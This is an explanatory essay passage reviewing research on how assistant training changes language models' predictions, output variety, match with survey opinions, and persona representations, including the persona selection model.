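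In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on older models. After training with human feedback, versions of Llama 2 and OLMo were worse than their base models at predicting web pages, news stories and even conversations with assistants. The feedback-trained models remained worse after further training on the same kinds of text. When they continued their own writing, they gave the most probable token an average probability of almost 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models. Li and colleagues suggest that an assistant has to make its own future text predictable to write a long, coherent answer.

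Newer models also lose variety. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) finds that stories beginning "Once upon a time" vary much less in meaning when they come from instruction-trained models than when they come from the corresponding base models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tested 13 versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. The same training method affected variety differently depending on the data, so the method alone isn't enough to predict how far a chat model's probabilities have moved.

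### Whose opinions the probabilities match

Opinion surveys can be used to measure these changes because they show how real people's answers are distributed. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared the probabilities nine models gave to the answer options of 1,498 survey questions with Americans' answers. They scored how closely each model matched 60 demographic groups, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Answers further from a group's own on the answer scale count as larger errors.

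The base models were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate views. OpenAI's models trained with feedback were closer to liberal, wealthy and well-educated people than to other groups. But one of them, text-davinci-003, matched liberals less well than the base model davinci did, scoring 0.721 against 0.774. For very conservative people, the scores were 0.661 and 0.772. The newer model's match was worse partly because it typically gave one option a probability above 0.99, while real liberals disagree with each other. Telling the models to answer as members of a group usually improved the match, but only modestly.

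These models are now old, and the study used multiple-choice questions, where the order of the options can influence a model's answers. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by having models answer in their own words as individual interview participants. Another model then sorted the answers into categories. They also asked the models directly for a fact about the population, namely what share of people would choose each option.

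They used 59 questions about economics and three pairs of models, each with a base version and a version trained further as an assistant. The results for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo pair show the pattern. An error of 1 means that answers are off by one step on the four-step scale on average:

| | Error when answering as participants | Error when estimating shares |
|---|---|---|
| Base version | 0.443 | 0.460 |
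| Assistant version | 0.643 | 0.347 |
| Equal shares for all options | 0.582 | 0.582 |

The assistant version was better at estimating what people think, but when it answered as individual participants, it did worse than assuming equal shares for each answer. All three base versions were better than their assistant versions at answering as participants. The base versions also reproduced differences between groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, more accurately. They shrank these differences to about 70% of their real size, while the assistant versions roughly doubled them.

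A chat model might estimate accurately how many investors panic after a crash and still write 100 diaries in which every investor panics. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) measures this loss of variety by how often two answers to the same survey question match. Answers from three small chat models had only about a third to two thirds of the variety of human answers. Training the models on real survey answers brought that variety closer to the human level.

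Grief-Albert and colleagues caution that their survey dates from 2019, while the models' training text extends to 2024 or 2025. They also couldn't test whether the pattern holds for the largest models, because developers don't release the base versions.

### The assistant as one of the characters

The imitations may be poor because a chat model produces an assistant's idea of a survey participant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop the theory behind this suggestion in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a base model learns to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They distinguish this character from the network that produces its words, much like a character in a novel from the novel's author.

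Some of the evidence comes from persona vectors, directions in a model's activity that correspond to character traits. Chen and colleagues described them in 2025. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) have the model write some texts that show a trait such as humour and others that show its opposite. After another model discards the failed attempts, they subtract the average activity for one set from the average for the other, much as Lepori and colleagues did for plausible and implausible events.

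Adding this direction to the model's activity while it writes should strengthen the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the procedure at 17 points during the training of a 7-billion-parameter base model. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of training, and these early directions still influenced the finished chat model. This fits the idea that assistant training draws on characters the base model had already learned. But they tested only four traits and replicated the results on only one other model of similar size.

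A persona vector, like a direction for fear or joy, wouldn't show that a model represents who lost money. For example, the direction for humour might make "celebrated" more probable by making the text more satirical.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped 275 roles in three open chat models. The main direction along which the roles differed ran from fantastical characters, such as ghosts and bards, to consultants and reviewers, with the default Assistant close to the consultants and reviewers. When they pushed base models towards the Assistant and had them complete "My job is to", the models wrote more often as therapists or consultants. The Assistant character therefore seems to build on helpful people in the training text. But the directions that distinguished the roles accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in the models' activity during ordinary conversations,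 so much of that activity involves something other than choosing a role.

A role in the prompt doesn't necessarily replace the Assistant. When Lu and colleagues told one model that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that Alibaba had developed it. After they steered its activations away from the Assistant, it claimed to come from São Paulo. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found that assigned personas did shift a chat model's preferences among 500 tasks. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) shows that assistant training changes the effects of personas unevenly. One stage of Olmo 3's training strengthened them in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks. No single correction would therefore recover the base model's response to "a short seller wrote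 this".

The Assistant's preferences can affect text that someone else is supposed to have written. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between two requests: a simple probability problem for heads, or help with a mass poisoning for tails. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In many variations of the test, its base model usually gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. A chat model might likewise make a happy ending to a crash more probable because the Assistant prefers one, not because authors usually write one.

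Marks and colleagues observe informally that chat models, except in the coin test, tend to continue plain text much as base models do. Given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat format, one model continued with a fragment of a computer file. In its *persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the theory, Anthropic is confident that the theory describes an important part of how assistants behave, but less sure how complete it is and whether it will still hold after longer assistant training.

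### What one can infer from "panicked"

Which question a chat model answers depends largely on the prompt:

| Prompt | What the answer mainly reflects |
|---|---|
| The market sentence as plain text | what an author would write, with some influence from assistant training |
| A request to continue a satirical column | how the Assistant imitates a satirist |
| "What share of investors panic in a crash?" | what the Assistant states about people |
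| "Are you afraid of a crash?" | what the Assistant says about itself |

If a base model prefers "panicked", we can safely infer that the word fits the kinds of text to which the model assigns high probability, but not that the model fears crashes. The same model would prefer "celebrated" in the short seller's diary, and that wouldn't show that it was pleased about them. Andreas similarly argues that a model trained on text by people who contradict each other has no single belief of its own about a disputed question, only the beliefs of whichever author it is simulating.

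A model needs internal representations of emotion to predict frightened characters, so finding them doesn't show that the model itself is afraid. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that probes detect emotion as well in base models as in chat models. If a chat model says it dreads a crash, it is speaking as the Assistant character. Marks and colleagues think such statements probably arise because the model predicts what a person in the Assistant's position would express. That leaves open whether the system feels anything, but the statement alone is poor evidence that it does.

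A chat model's answer is also weaker evidence about text frequencies than a base model's, since it combines those frequencies with the effects of rewards. A base model is therefore better for comparing predictions with corpus counts. Researchers who have only a chat model can still compare its predictions for the shareholder and for the investor who had bet on the fall. If the rewards change the gap between "panicked" and "celebrated" by the same amount for both investors, the change cancels out. It won't cancel if raters accept panic from a shareholder but dislike reading about someone who celebrates while others lose their savings.
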